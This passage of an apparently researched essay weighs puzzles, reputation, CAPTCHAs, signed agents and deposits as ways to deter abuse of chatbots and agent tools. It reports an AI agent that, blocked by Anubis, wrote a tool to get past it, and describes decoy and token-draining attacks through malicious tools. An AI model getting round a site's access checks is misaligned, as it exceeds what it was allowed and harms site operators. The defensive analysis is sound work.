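Plain flooding takes about 5,000 rented machines, at a total cost of $479 an hour. The attacker could instead buy 5,000 hijacked computers that, as in the earlier email example, cost 10 cents each and last ten days. If they are as fast as the rented machines and always on, the flood costs about $2 an hour, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity.

The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* gives two answers to this problem. The first is that attackers who use hijacked computers this way give up the money they could make by mining cryptocurrency with them. The second is that heavy processor use makes a laptop's fans loud, so the owner may notice and clean up the machine. The first answer is weak if hijacked computers sell for a few cents, because that price should already reflect what they could earn in other uses. The second would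 shorten the ten days. According to the FAQ, the defence is meant for low-to-mid-effort attacks, which is a more modest aim than Laurie and Clayton set for email.

A queue like Tor's would suit someone who offers a free language model on their own hardware, where overload is the main danger. An ordinary website can also immediately give each visitor a separate puzzle, so it should be easier to protect from inflation than an onion service.

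The queue wouldn't protect a public agent whose owner pays by the token, because the puzzles appear only when requests exceed capacity, and a patient denial-of-wallet attacker stays below that limit. The owner could tie the puzzles' difficulty to spending instead, but then an attacker could make them harder for everyone by wasting a little of the owner's money.

### Anubis

AI companies and others run crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect training data. According to Xe Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, many crawlers ignore a site's instructions and request the same pages repeatedly. Iaso wrote Anubis after crawlers overwhelmed a server that held Iaso's code.

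Anubis sits between a website and its visitors. It challenges any visitor whose software identifies itself as an ordinary browser, which most crawlers also do. It sends the visitor a page with a small JavaScript program that solves a puzzle like Hashcash's. Anubis counts the leading zeros in hexadecimal digits instead of bits, so each additional zero means 16 times as much work. Once the browser solves the puzzle, the site gives it a cookie that lets it in for a week.

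Iaso's stated aim was to protect servers from crawlers, and the puzzle was only part of the method. Iaso expected most crawlers to fail because they couldn't run JavaScript or lacked the modern browser features that Anubis uses. If a crawler solves the puzzle, Anubis lets it in, on the grounds that it is then "functionally a browser".

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy worked out in August 2025 what the puzzle costs a crawler that can solve it. As Ormandy, in *Anubis*, explains, the default difficulty was then four zeros, or 65,536 attempts on average. A free machine from Google's cloud service can make about 2.1 million attempts a second. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub as a rough count of the sites using it:

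11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes of computing on a free machine would therefore buy a week's access to every one of those sites.

This assumes that the crawler keeps its cookies. The table shows the cost if it instead solves a new puzzle for every page, at Ormandy's speed and the 9.6 cents an hour that Lee and colleagues used for a two-core machine. It also shows the wait in a phone's browser, at the speed of about 100,000 attempts a second that semiquaver, a Hacker News commenter, reported for an iPhone 17.

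| Zeros required | Average attempts | Crawler's cost per million pages | Wait in the phone's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | Less than 1 cent | 0.003 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | $0.83 | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 | 1.05 million | $13 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 16.8 million | $213 | Nearly 3 minutes |

Even with six zeros, each page costs the crawler only about a fiftieth of a cent. The phone is slow mainly because the puzzle runs as JavaScript. A program semiquaver wrote uses the same phone's processor directly and makes more than 200 million attempts a second, about 2,000 times as many as the JavaScript version. Hashcash's gap in speed was between old and new computers, while the gap with Anubis is between a visitor who uses a browser and a crawler whose author has written a faster solver.

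### Crawlers learn to solve it

Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, had been using Anubis successfully. In an August 2025 statement, reposted in Pro's *Codeberg*, it reported that many AI crawlers were slowing its site badly and could now solve Anubis's challenges. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* adds that some of the bots came from networks run by Huawei. Codeberg stopped them by blocking ranges of internet addresses, which it had forgotten to block on the pages that Anubis protected.

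Kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code and mailing lists, had the same trouble. Ryabitsev-Prime, one of its administrators, had evidence that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros, and found that six made the site usable only for "extremely patient people". Jonathan Corbet, an editor of the Linux news site LWN, had expected crawlers' authors to add code to solve Anubis's puzzles once they got in the way, and so hadn't been tempted to install it.

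Writing that code has since become easier. In July 2026 a developer asked an AI agent to read a discussion on kernel.org, and Anubis blocked the agent. Zakaria (2026) describes in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* how the agent then wrote a tool to get in. The tool tries to solve the puzzle directly and opens a real browser if that fails.

### The puzzle or the browser?

Some administrators still find Anubis useful. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported using it "with quite some success", but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. We can't tell from such reports whether the computation stopped the crawlers or they just couldn't run JavaScript, since a crawler that can't run it fails however easy the puzzle is. A site could test this by giving half its visitors a real puzzle and the other half a page that only checks for JavaScript,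 but none of these accounts includes such a test.

The project's choices suggest that the browser check matters more than the proof of work. Iaso's first version required five zeros by default, and Ormandy found that four were required. A later default policy, in *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, requires two from visitors that look like ordinary browsers, which takes a crawler almost no computation. Mildly suspicious visitors get no puzzle and only have to follow an automatic page refresh. *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, a 2025 post on the project's blog, says that adding proof of work "may have been a mistake".

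The longer-term plan, according to AIToolly (2026), is to replace most puzzles with checks that recognise automated browsers, for instance by how they draw fonts. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced in September 2026 that the next version would offer a memory-bound puzzle, which should narrow the gap between browsers and faster programs. The puzzle relies on WebAssembly, a way to run compiled code in a browser. In *I hate compilers*, Iaso worried about locking out people who have turned WebAssembly off.

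The browser check isn't permanent protection either, because Zakaria's tool can pass it by running a browser. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62314* (2026) also describes a flaw that let visitors skip the challenge until a new version fixed it.

It isn't clear which machines do the computing when a crawler solves these puzzles. Ryabitsev-Prime suggested that it might happen on home devices such as televisions, which crawlers use to disguise where they are. Others in the discussion thought central servers did it. The answer hardly matters to the crawler's operator, because the computing costs 83 cents per million pages.

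### How hard a chatbot's puzzle would have to be

A request to a public chatbot costs its owner far more than a page view does, so the chatbot's puzzle would have to be harder. At spam's rate of return, a session capped at 10 cents is worth 0.1 cents to the attacker, so solving the puzzle has to cost the attacker more than 0.1 cents. The formula from the email analysis, C > 86,400 · p/K, gives the number of seconds the puzzle must exceed.

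| Attacker's computers | Daily cost of each (K) | Puzzle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, at 9.6 cents an hour | 230 cents | 38 seconds |
| Hijacked, at 10 cents for ten days | 1 cent | 2.4 hours |

A puzzle like Anubis's that takes 38 seconds on the rented machine would take at least 13 minutes in the iPhone's browser. A memory-bound puzzle might cut the wait to close to a minute or two, which a user might accept before a long research task but not before a short question. No puzzle that people would wait for could deter an attacker with hijacked computers.

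Anubis is therefore a better fit for services where each request costs little to serve, such as an AI company's documentation or a free search page. There it can keep out simple crawlers, and it doesn't need to be expensive for determined ones.

### Making the model do the work

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes making agents use up tokens instead of processor time. It comes from largely the same team that developed the decoy attack. With a reasoning gate, an agent must solve a word puzzle before it can use a website or an MCP server. The clues draw on several fields, and the first letters of the answers spell a word. In one easy example, the answers are Iliad, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which spell "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and vaguer clues.

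They list four requirements for a good gate:

- **Asymmetry:** the service can create and check puzzles cheaply, but solving them is expensive.
- **Scale:** the service can produce billions of different puzzles at little cost.
- **Robustness:** web searches, solver programs and low-paid workers offer no cheap way around them, and checking an answer doesn't expose the server to new attacks.
- **Compatibility:** the service can adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text can take part.

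By these standards, ordinary proof of work has two faults. Attackers with botnets or graphics processors can solve it cheaply, and an agent that only reads and writes text can't run the puzzle software. The second fault matters less for an agent that can write and run its own program, as Zakaria's can.

A language model writes the gates in advance, and the service stores them with their answers. Checking a reply only means comparing two words.

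### What the 9.2-fold ratio measures

Kumar and colleagues report that solving a gate took up to 9.2 times as many tokens as creating it. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle from the hardest set, and DeepSeek-R1 used about 46,000 to solve one correctly. DeepSeek-R1 was the least efficient of the reasoning models, and the average ratio for these models was 6.4.

Wrong answers probably account for much of the ratio. On a set of puzzles of mixed difficulty, DeepSeek-R1 used only 5,000 tokens per attempt but was right 37% of the time. OpenAI's o3 used 4,500 and was right 61% of the time, so it needed about 7,400 tokens per correct answer. If those puzzles also took 4,900 tokens to write, the ratio for o3 would be only 1.5. Better models fail less often, so progress in AI tends to lower the ratio.

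The ratio also measures tokens rather than money. Kumar and colleagues chose tokens because providers' prices partly reflect commercial strategy, but attackers pay those prices. Suppose the service writes a puzzle with a model that costs $20 per million output tokens, and the attacker solves it with one that costs a tenth as much. The service then pays 9.8 cents to write the puzzle, and the attacker pays 9.2 cents to solve it. The service could use a cheaper model too, as long as it writes sound puzzles. In GPT-4o's case, 46% of the puzzles were unsolvable, compared with 4% for o3-mini and none for o3. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gates cost more to create than they would like.

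In trials, agents passed far more easily than people.

| Who tried | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Agents using a website (o3-mini, o3) | 20 of 20 | 2 min 35 s, 4 min 50 s |
| Agents using an MCP server (o3-mini, o3) | 20 of 20 | 30 s, 17 s |

These results suggest that attackers couldn't save money by hiring people to solve the gates. But the results also mean that a service with human visitors needs another way to let them in, and Kumar and colleagues suggest accounts or proof of a genuine device. Attackers would then use whichever way in was cheaper, so the gate could protect the service no better than the check on human visitors does.

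Kumar and colleagues also tested two ways an attacker might adapt. Showing a model many solved examples raised its accuracy by three to five percentage points. Training it on them had mixed results and didn't clearly reduce the tokens used. These tests covered only four older or smaller models, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker with a large budget could do.

### A check that costs the service almost nothing

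*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) instead uses puzzles to admit agents to a service and keep out simple scripts, which can flood it without paying for a model. A program fills a story template with random facts, adds a question about the story, and calculates the answer directly from those facts. Creating and checking a puzzle therefore takes about a third of a millisecond and no tokens. Cheaper models still lower an attacker's costs, but they no longer give the attacker an advantage over the service.

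Eight inexpensive models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. They used about 1,650 tokens on average, mostly to read the story. That many tokens would cost just under 0.9 cents at the Claude Opus 5.5 price and about 0.09 cents with a model at a tenth of that price. The lower figure is slightly less than the 0.1 cents that a session with a 10-cent cap is worth to the attacker. A more demanding question could raise the cost to 0.1 cents, but honest agents would pay more too.

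Attackers might avoid even this cost. Xu and Li point out that a client could use a model to pass the check and then let a script do the rest. If one pass covers 100 requests, the cost per request falls to a hundredth. One of their two simple scripts answered 21% of the questions correctly without a model, so it would get through in about five tries on average unless the service limits failures. Someone who collects enough puzzles could also work out the templates and write a better script, so Xu and Li advise replacing the templates regularly.

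Both kinds of puzzle could suit search tools and MCP servers that serve agents without requiring accounts. But the puzzles can't be too hard, because honest users have to pay to solve them too. A puzzle that takes 4,500 output tokens to solve adds 9 cents on Opus 5.5, more than half the cost of the 17-cent web search in the first section.

Someone who steals the key to a model account can solve the puzzles at the owner's expense, and harder puzzles only increase the owner's loss. A malicious tool like the one in *LeechHijack* could also pass the puzzles to other people's agents to solve, because the puzzles are short text questions like the exam questions used in that paper.

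Reasoning gates would also create a new opening for attacks by content. To get past them, an agent must be willing to solve laborious puzzles set by a website it doesn't know, and the decoy attack exploits that willingness. A malicious site could present a decoy as a gate, and the agent couldn't easily tell the difference. The host would need to limit how many tokens an agent may use to enter any one site, and honest sites would have to keep their gates below that limit.

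## Can reputation separate honest senders from abusers?

Proof of work burdens an honest visitor at least as much as an abuser. A reputation system treats senders according to their past behaviour. A mail provider can deliver messages from a company whose mail people want and reject a known spammer's without reading them. This works only if the provider can recognise returning senders and abusers can't cheaply switch to a new identity once they have a bad reputation.

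### Recognising a sender

The oldest email reputation systems track internet addresses. Blocklist operators record addresses that have sent spam, and mail servers check the address of each connecting computer against the list. Large providers still use blocklists, but blocklists didn't stop the Storm botnet. Spammers can move to new machines, and honest senders who share an address with a spammer may be blocked too.

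A domain name, such as example.com, is more useful because the owner keeps it when changing servers. But email's original design lets anyone put any address in the From line. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes three standards that deal with this.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server uses a published key to check the signature.

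SPF checks the "envelope" address, which mail servers use among themselves and readers don't normally see. A spammer can pass SPF with their own domain on the envelope while the From line shows a bank's. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) prevents this by requiring the domain in the From line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy telling receiving servers whether to take no action on messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or reject them.

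Abusers can pass these checks too. *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, 2011) found SPF records for 37% of the domains on a blocklist, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some spammers' records authorised every IP address, so mail from any hijacked computer could pass.

### How Gmail scored domains

Authentication makes it harder for forgers to damage or exploit a domain's reputation, so a provider can keep a useful record for each domain. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail did this. Gmail scored each domain from 0 (only spam) to 100 (no spam), based on users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" and the filter's own past decisions about the domain's mail.

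According to the summary in *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), Gmail sent messages from domains scoring below about 5 to spam and those from domains scoring above about 80 to the inbox. A statistical filter decided the rest. These thresholds are approximate, but most domains scored near one end of the scale anyway. Most good domains scored between 90 and 100, according to a passage of Taylor's paper quoted in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007). eBay scored 98.2, which was enough for Gmail to whitelist it. Many of the messages from domains in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with poor habits.

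According to Metro, the system could identify the sender of about 74% of legitimate messages and 40% of spam. Metro noticed that the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest. If Gmail had rejected every message whose sender it couldn't identify, about a quarter of legitimate mail would have been lost.

The score also depended on people reporting spam. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, warns that many users rarely or never do. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the system treats silence as approval, it will count most of those messages as legitimate.

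### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo could require authentication only once enough legitimate senders used it. In October 2023, they announced that anyone who sends their users at least 5,000 messages a day would have to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, and they began applying the rules in 2024. Microsoft followed in 2025. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* explains that since 5 May of that year, noncompliant messages from large senders go to the junk folder, and that Outlook.com may reject them if the problem continues.

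According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, these limits are 5 and 15 reports a day. Above 0.3%, a sender has more trouble reaching inboxes and can't get Google's help with delivery problems. Google began enforcing its requirements more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

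The rules increased authentication. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier requirement had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. These figures don't measure how much spam people received, because a spammer who starts to authenticate also reduces the count.

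Many domain owners did only the minimum. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found DMARC records for 458,467 of the internet's million most popular domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of these records had a policy to quarantine or reject all messages that failed DMARC checks. The rules accept a policy of taking no action, and 58,064 domains had published an identical one-line record with that policy.

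### Why newcomers have to pay

A spammer whose domain has a ruined reputation can register another for less than a dollar. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that when new identities are free, a community can't fully trust newcomers without letting cheaters start again.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see how the player using each name has acted in the past, but any player can take a new name for free.

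When names are permanent, everyone cooperates because players can punish a cheater in the next round. A cheater who can get a new name for free avoids this punishment by coming back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose making newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with probability q.

How large does q have to be? A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and being cheated costs the newcomer 2, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra 1 by cheating. Being a newcomer for a round is therefore worse than being established by

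2q(1 − α) + qα = q(2 − α)

Cheating an established player gains 1. The cheat pays for it only by staying for the next round, which happens with probability 1 − α. To deter cheating, the community therefore needs

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be at least 0.58, so established players must cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings. This lowers the average payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Punishing newcomers only after someone has cheated, for example, doesn't help, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

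Real communities impose milder forms of these dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. Traders of cards for the game Magic expected the person without a reputation to send their card first.

The dues would be unnecessary if each person could have only one name. Friedman and Resnick describe how an intermediary could check a person's real identity and sign a single pseudonym for them without seeing it. A cheat couldn't get a second signed name, and honest people would stay anonymous. But someone would have to verify everyone's identity, which is much more work than opening an email account.

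### When a bad record deters abuse

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let k be the cost of a new identity, V the value of the old one to the person who would lose it, and G what that person can gain from abuse before being caught. Reputation deters abuse if

k + V > G

If a spammer buys a domain for $1 and plans to abandon it, V is zero. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 per million messages, and at that rate the spammer recovers the $1 after about 127,000 messages. A provider that recognises the domain as a source of spam before then makes it unprofitable.

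For a public chatbot, G is the amount an account can waste multiplied by v, the attacker's gain for each dollar the victim loses. Suppose opening an account costs 0.3 cents and the chatbot's owner closes any account that wastes its whole allowance. For attackers who only waste tokens, the table uses a v of 0.01, the same as for spam. For attackers who use the tokens, it uses 0.2, roughly the figure for *LeechHijack*.

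| Account and attacker | k | V | G | Does abuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, 50-cent allowance, tokens wasted | 0.3 cents | 0 | 0.5 cents | Yes |
| New, 5-cent allowance, tokens wasted | 0.3 cents | 0 | 0.05 cents | No |
| New, 5-cent allowance, tokens used | 0.3 cents | 0 | 1 cent | Yes |
| Established, $5 allowance, tokens used by its owner | 0.3 cents | $20 | $1 | No |
| The same account, hijacked for 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 | $1 | Yes |

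A small allowance for new accounts is a form of dues. It deters attackers who only waste tokens, but it also inconveniences every honest newcomer with a long task. The owner can be more generous to established customers because they have something to lose. Someone who hijacks an established customer's account does not, because the $20 belongs to the customer.

### How attackers get a good name

Spammers learned early to use other people's reputations. According to Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, they opened thousands of accounts at free email services, whose outgoing mail was authenticated and came from a reputable domain. A recipient couldn't block such a domain without losing mail from millions of honest users. Each service had to find the spammers itself, which was harder than filtering incoming mail because it often couldn't see how recipients classified the messages.

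An attacker can also get a record of normal use by hijacking an existing account, and stolen passwords are plentiful. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, cited in *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), found that attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of confirmed breaches.

Abusers can also spread their activity over many identities that each do very little. Spamhaus (2025), which runs widely used blocklists, noted that the push for authentication was aimed mainly at bulk senders and didn't yet affect small ones. Google adds up the messages from all of a domain's subdomains, so a spammer needs separate domains to stay under the threshold. Sending a million messages a day at 4,000 per domain takes 250 domains, which cost up to $250 in total. If the spammer earned money at Storm's rate, the domains would have to last 32 days to pay for themselves. Gmail's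 ordinary filters still apply below the threshold, so many domains would probably fail sooner. But a spammer with a more profitable product could afford to replace them.

Attackers can also prepare identities in advance or buy ones that others have prepared. An account that has behaved well for a year has already earned a good reputation, and if its owner can sell it, the buyer gets that reputation too. For that buyer, k is the market price of an aged account. Reputation then deters abuse only if an aged account costs more than an abuser can earn from it. A seller who ages thousands of accounts automatically may be able to keep the price low.

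### What a CAPTCHA costs to beat

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to make new accounts more expensive. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial services that solve them, making 100 attempts for each combination of service and defence on websites they had built. The services charged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a range that includes the table's 0.3 cents each ($3 per thousand).

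| Defence | How it decides | Services offering solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Background checks, with an image puzzle if needed | 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Background checks of the browser | 6 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | Image puzzle | 2 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Harder image puzzle | 2 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Score for the visitor's session | 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

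The score-based reCAPTCHA v3 did much better than the puzzles, but the average success rate across services makes it look more expensive to beat than it is. An attacker can choose the best service, which succeeded 63% of the time. Even at that service's highest price of $3 per thousand attempts, a successful attempt costs less than half a cent. The failures would matter more if the website limited repeated attempts.

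An attacker with a trusted account doesn't need a CAPTCHA-solving service. Ousat and colleagues connected AI agents to a Chrome browser signed in to a Google account. With a newly created account, reCAPTCHA v3 gave the agents a score of 0.1 out of 1 and the website blocked them. With an established account and its browsing history, they scored at least 0.7 and the website let them in. New accounts were at a disadvantage here too, but an agent could use a reputation that a person had built.

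The account's reputation also stayed high with repeated use. In 800 further attempts with the established account, every login the agents completed scored at least 0.9. The other attempts failed because the agent didn't finish filling in the form. Once the account was in place, the defence added no measurable cost per attempt.

Ousat and colleagues already had the established account, so they didn't measure what one would cost an attacker. Suppose it costs $10 and each capped chatbot session is worth 0.1 cents to the attacker. The account must then last 10,000 sessions to pay for itself. If the chatbot's owner allows each account 20 sessions a day, that takes 500 days. But if the attacker uses the account on 100 websites with the same limit, it takes only five days, and each site gets just 100 sessions. Google would be better placed than any one site to notice the pattern, but the experiment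 was too small to show whether it would.

Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to something an attacker can't easily move, such as a particular phone. Apple and Google already let apps check that they are running on a genuine device. Requiring this check would make stolen or purchased accounts less useful, but it would also exclude honest people whose devices don't support it.

### Signed agents and listed tools

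Many website owners want to admit some agents and keep out others, so they need more than a test of whether a visitor is human. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites with various defences. Some agents got past every defence, including Anubis. But the researchers could distinguish all six from human visitors and from each other by small technical details of their connections and browsers, and features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

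A website could use these details to recognise which product is visiting, but not who is using it or why. The details can also change with any software update. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because the agents' addresses changed too easily for a blocklist to stay up to date.

Signed requests would let honest agents identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, applies the idea behind DKIM to web requests. The company that runs an agent signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so a website can check who is responsible. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. Cloudflare, which checks such signatures, provided services to 22.7% of websites as of May 2026, according to Fayolle and colleagues' paper.

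A signature lets a chatbot's owner keep a record for each agent operator and set a spending limit for it. Abusers can sign requests too, just as they can sign email, so a new key deserves no more trust than a new email domain. Millions of people may share a large operator's key, as they do a free email service's domain. If one of them attacks a chatbot, its owner can either block the operator, which also blocks all its honest users, or ask the operator to find the attacker. If the operator gave each user a lasting pseudonym and included it in the signed request, the chatbot's owner could limit only the attacker.

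Tools need identities as well, since an agent's owner has to decide which ones to connect. The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the domain or GitHub account that appears in a tool's name. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, but the registry leaves scanning the tools' code to others. Like a valid DKIM signature, a listing therefore verifies identity without providing the evidence of good behavior that a high Gmail score does.

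### A good name in the wrong hands

These checks don't help when an attacker takes over a tool that agents already trust, as in the document service attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied. The service keeps its domain, keys and place in the registry. Its signatures are still valid because the attacker controls the machine that makes them.

For a tool that runs on the owner's computer, the host can record a fingerprint of the approved code and refuse any version that doesn't match. This blocks a malicious update until someone reviews it. A remote service runs on its operator's machines, so the host sees only the results, which are supposed to change.

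A score based on past behaviour would also react slowly. Suppose a service has handled a million sessions without a complaint and handles 10,000 more each day. An attacker takes it over and drains every new session. Even if every victim reports it, the share of good sessions takes 25 days to fall to 80%. By then the attacker has drained 250,000 sessions, and the victims have lost $205,000 at 82 cents per session, the average for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues priced.

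Most victims probably wouldn't notice the attack, let alone report it. If only one drained session in 100 leads to a report and the registry counts the others as good, the attacker's score will stay at or above 99% however long the attack lasts. Silent email users cause the same problem, but a drained session is much harder to recognise than a spam message.

Counting only recent sessions would help if victims did report the attack. A score based on the last seven days would fall to 80% in about a day and a half. But a rival would also need far fewer false reports to ruin an honest tool's score.

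Hosts could report how many tokens each tool adds to a session, rather than relying on users. A registry could then warn owners if a tool's typical result grew from 3,000 tokens to 30,000. An attacker might then increase the length gradually or drain only a few customers, but either would reduce the damage. The registry would also have to allow for honest changes, such as a document service that starts returning whole documents instead of extracts.

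The service's rightful operator has a strong reason to protect its reputation, but an attacker who takes over the service loses nothing when that reputation is ruined. V is therefore zero for the attacker, whose only cost is the takeover. At spam's rate of return, the attacker earns $2,050 over the 25 days, about twice the $1,000 that the takeover cost in the earlier example.

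## Can charging money or deposits deter abuse?

An abuser can abandon a ruined reputation but can't recover money already spent. Every sender pays a fee, while a deposit is refunded unless the message turns out to be unwanted. Either can compensate the person who had to read the message, whereas proof of work uses the sender's computing time and gives the recipient nothing.

### How an attention bond works

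Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a deposit called an attention bond. The recipient announces a price for messages from strangers, say 5 cents. A stranger has to post a bond of at least that much, or the mail system destroys the message. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. A recipient who wants to hear from the sender again can add them to a list of approved senders, who don't need a bond.

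Let φ be the size of the bond and p the chance that the recipient keeps it. If a message is worth s to the sender and costs c to send, sending it is worthwhile when

s > c + pφ

With a fee of t, sending a message is worthwhile only if its value to the sender, s, exceeds the cost of sending it, c, plus the fee (s > c + t). Every sender pays the same fee, but the probability of losing a deposit, p, is low for welcome messages and high for unwanted ones.

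Suppose a conference sends a call for papers to 10,000 researchers who have never heard from it, and a spammer writes to a million people. The table compares a 5-cent fee with a 5-cent bond.

| Sender | Recipients who keep the bond | Lost to the fee | Lost to the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, fair recipients | 2% | $500 | $10 |
| Conference, some unfair recipients | 20% | $500 | $100 |
| Spammer | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 |

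The spammer would lose money even if far fewer recipients kept the bond. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned about 0.0033 cents per message that a mail server accepted. At that rate, a 5-cent bond makes spam unprofitable if one recipient in 1,500 keeps it. Bonded messages would reach the inbox and probably sell more, but even at 100 times Storm's earnings, one recipient in 15 would be enough. Many people never report spam, but so few need to that the system could return every bond after a week unless the recipient claimed it, and most spam would still lose money.

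Unfair recipients keep the bond even when they are glad to get the message. In the second row of the table, they cost the conference an extra $90. The total cost is 1 cent per message, so the call for papers is probably still worth sending, though the conference must first put up $500.

Loder and colleagues give four reasons why a recipient would return a bond they could keep. Returning it shows the sender that the recipient is interested. A reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who couldn't afford to lose them. Senders with limited time prefer recipients who cost less to contact. Two people who expect to keep writing to each other can avoid the trouble of collecting. None of these reasons gives much incentive to a recipient who wants nothing more from the sender and whose refunds nobody else can see.

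### The price a greedy recipient would set

Recipients can also be unfair by asking for too large a bond. In a simple version of Loder and colleagues' model, messages are worth between 0 and S cents to their senders after the cost of sending, with every value equally likely. Reading a message costs the recipient, on average, h cents more than it is worth. If the recipient keeps every bond, a bond of b cents brings in a share (S − b)/S of the messages and earns b − h on each. The recipient's income is highest when

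b = (S + h)/2

The best bond for senders and recipients together is b = h, because people then send only messages that are worth more to them than they cost the recipient. If S is 10 cents and h is 2 cents, the best bond is 2 cents, but the greedy recipient asks for 6 cents, which stops half of the messages worth sending.

Loder and colleagues acknowledge that a tax set by a government would do better in this respect. But a single tax can't reflect what different recipients want, and it would apply to messages between friends. In their model, bonds can do better than a filter that never makes a mistake. The filter would block a survey that wastes 2 cents' worth of the recipient's time, even if the researcher would pay 5 cents for an answer.

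Evidence from real senders is limited. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with email stamps in which charging made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. However, recipients didn't take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

### Tickets that only the sender can recover

*Bankable Postage for Network Services*, by Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, describes a related system for email and other online services. Senders get tickets in advance from a central server and attach one to each request. The recipient asks the server whether the ticket is valid and unused. If the message wasn't spam, the recipient can tell the server to refund the ticket to the sender's balance.

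The recipient can only choose whether to refund the ticket, so they gain nothing by treating an honest sender as a spammer. But an honest sender loses a ticket whenever a recipient forgets to refund it.

### Goodmail

The best-known commercial trial charged senders a fee. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced that they would give preferential delivery to email certified by the company Goodmail. *Goodmail, One Year Later* (Seltzer, 2007) explains that Goodmail vetted senders and charged approved senders for each message. AOL let these messages past its usual spam filters and displayed them with a special mark.

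The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, led the opposition. According to EFF (2006), the price was a quarter of a cent per message, or $1,300 a year for a weekly newsletter with 10,000 subscribers. EFF feared that noncommercial mailing lists would have to pay or see their mail blocked. It also argued that AOL and Yahoo would have a reason to make their filters worse, because senders would buy certification only if the ordinary filters blocked legitimate mail. A petition collected almost 46,000 signatures, though Seltzer noticed that many had names like "buy vicodin online".

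AOL replied that the service was voluntary and pointed to its free whitelist for reputable senders, according to BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006). AOL also compared the expected revenue to a lemonade stand's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters* (2006) reported that some charities strongly opposed paying, while the American Red Cross was interested.

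A year after the announcement, Seltzer found no evidence of the harm opponents had predicted. AOL said joining the free whitelist had become simpler. EFF later described a "sort of detente" in which both companies promised to keep their free whitelists. But few senders were using Goodmail. It had just over 300 brands, only one of them a bank as far as Seltzer could see, and the Red Cross was still setting it up.

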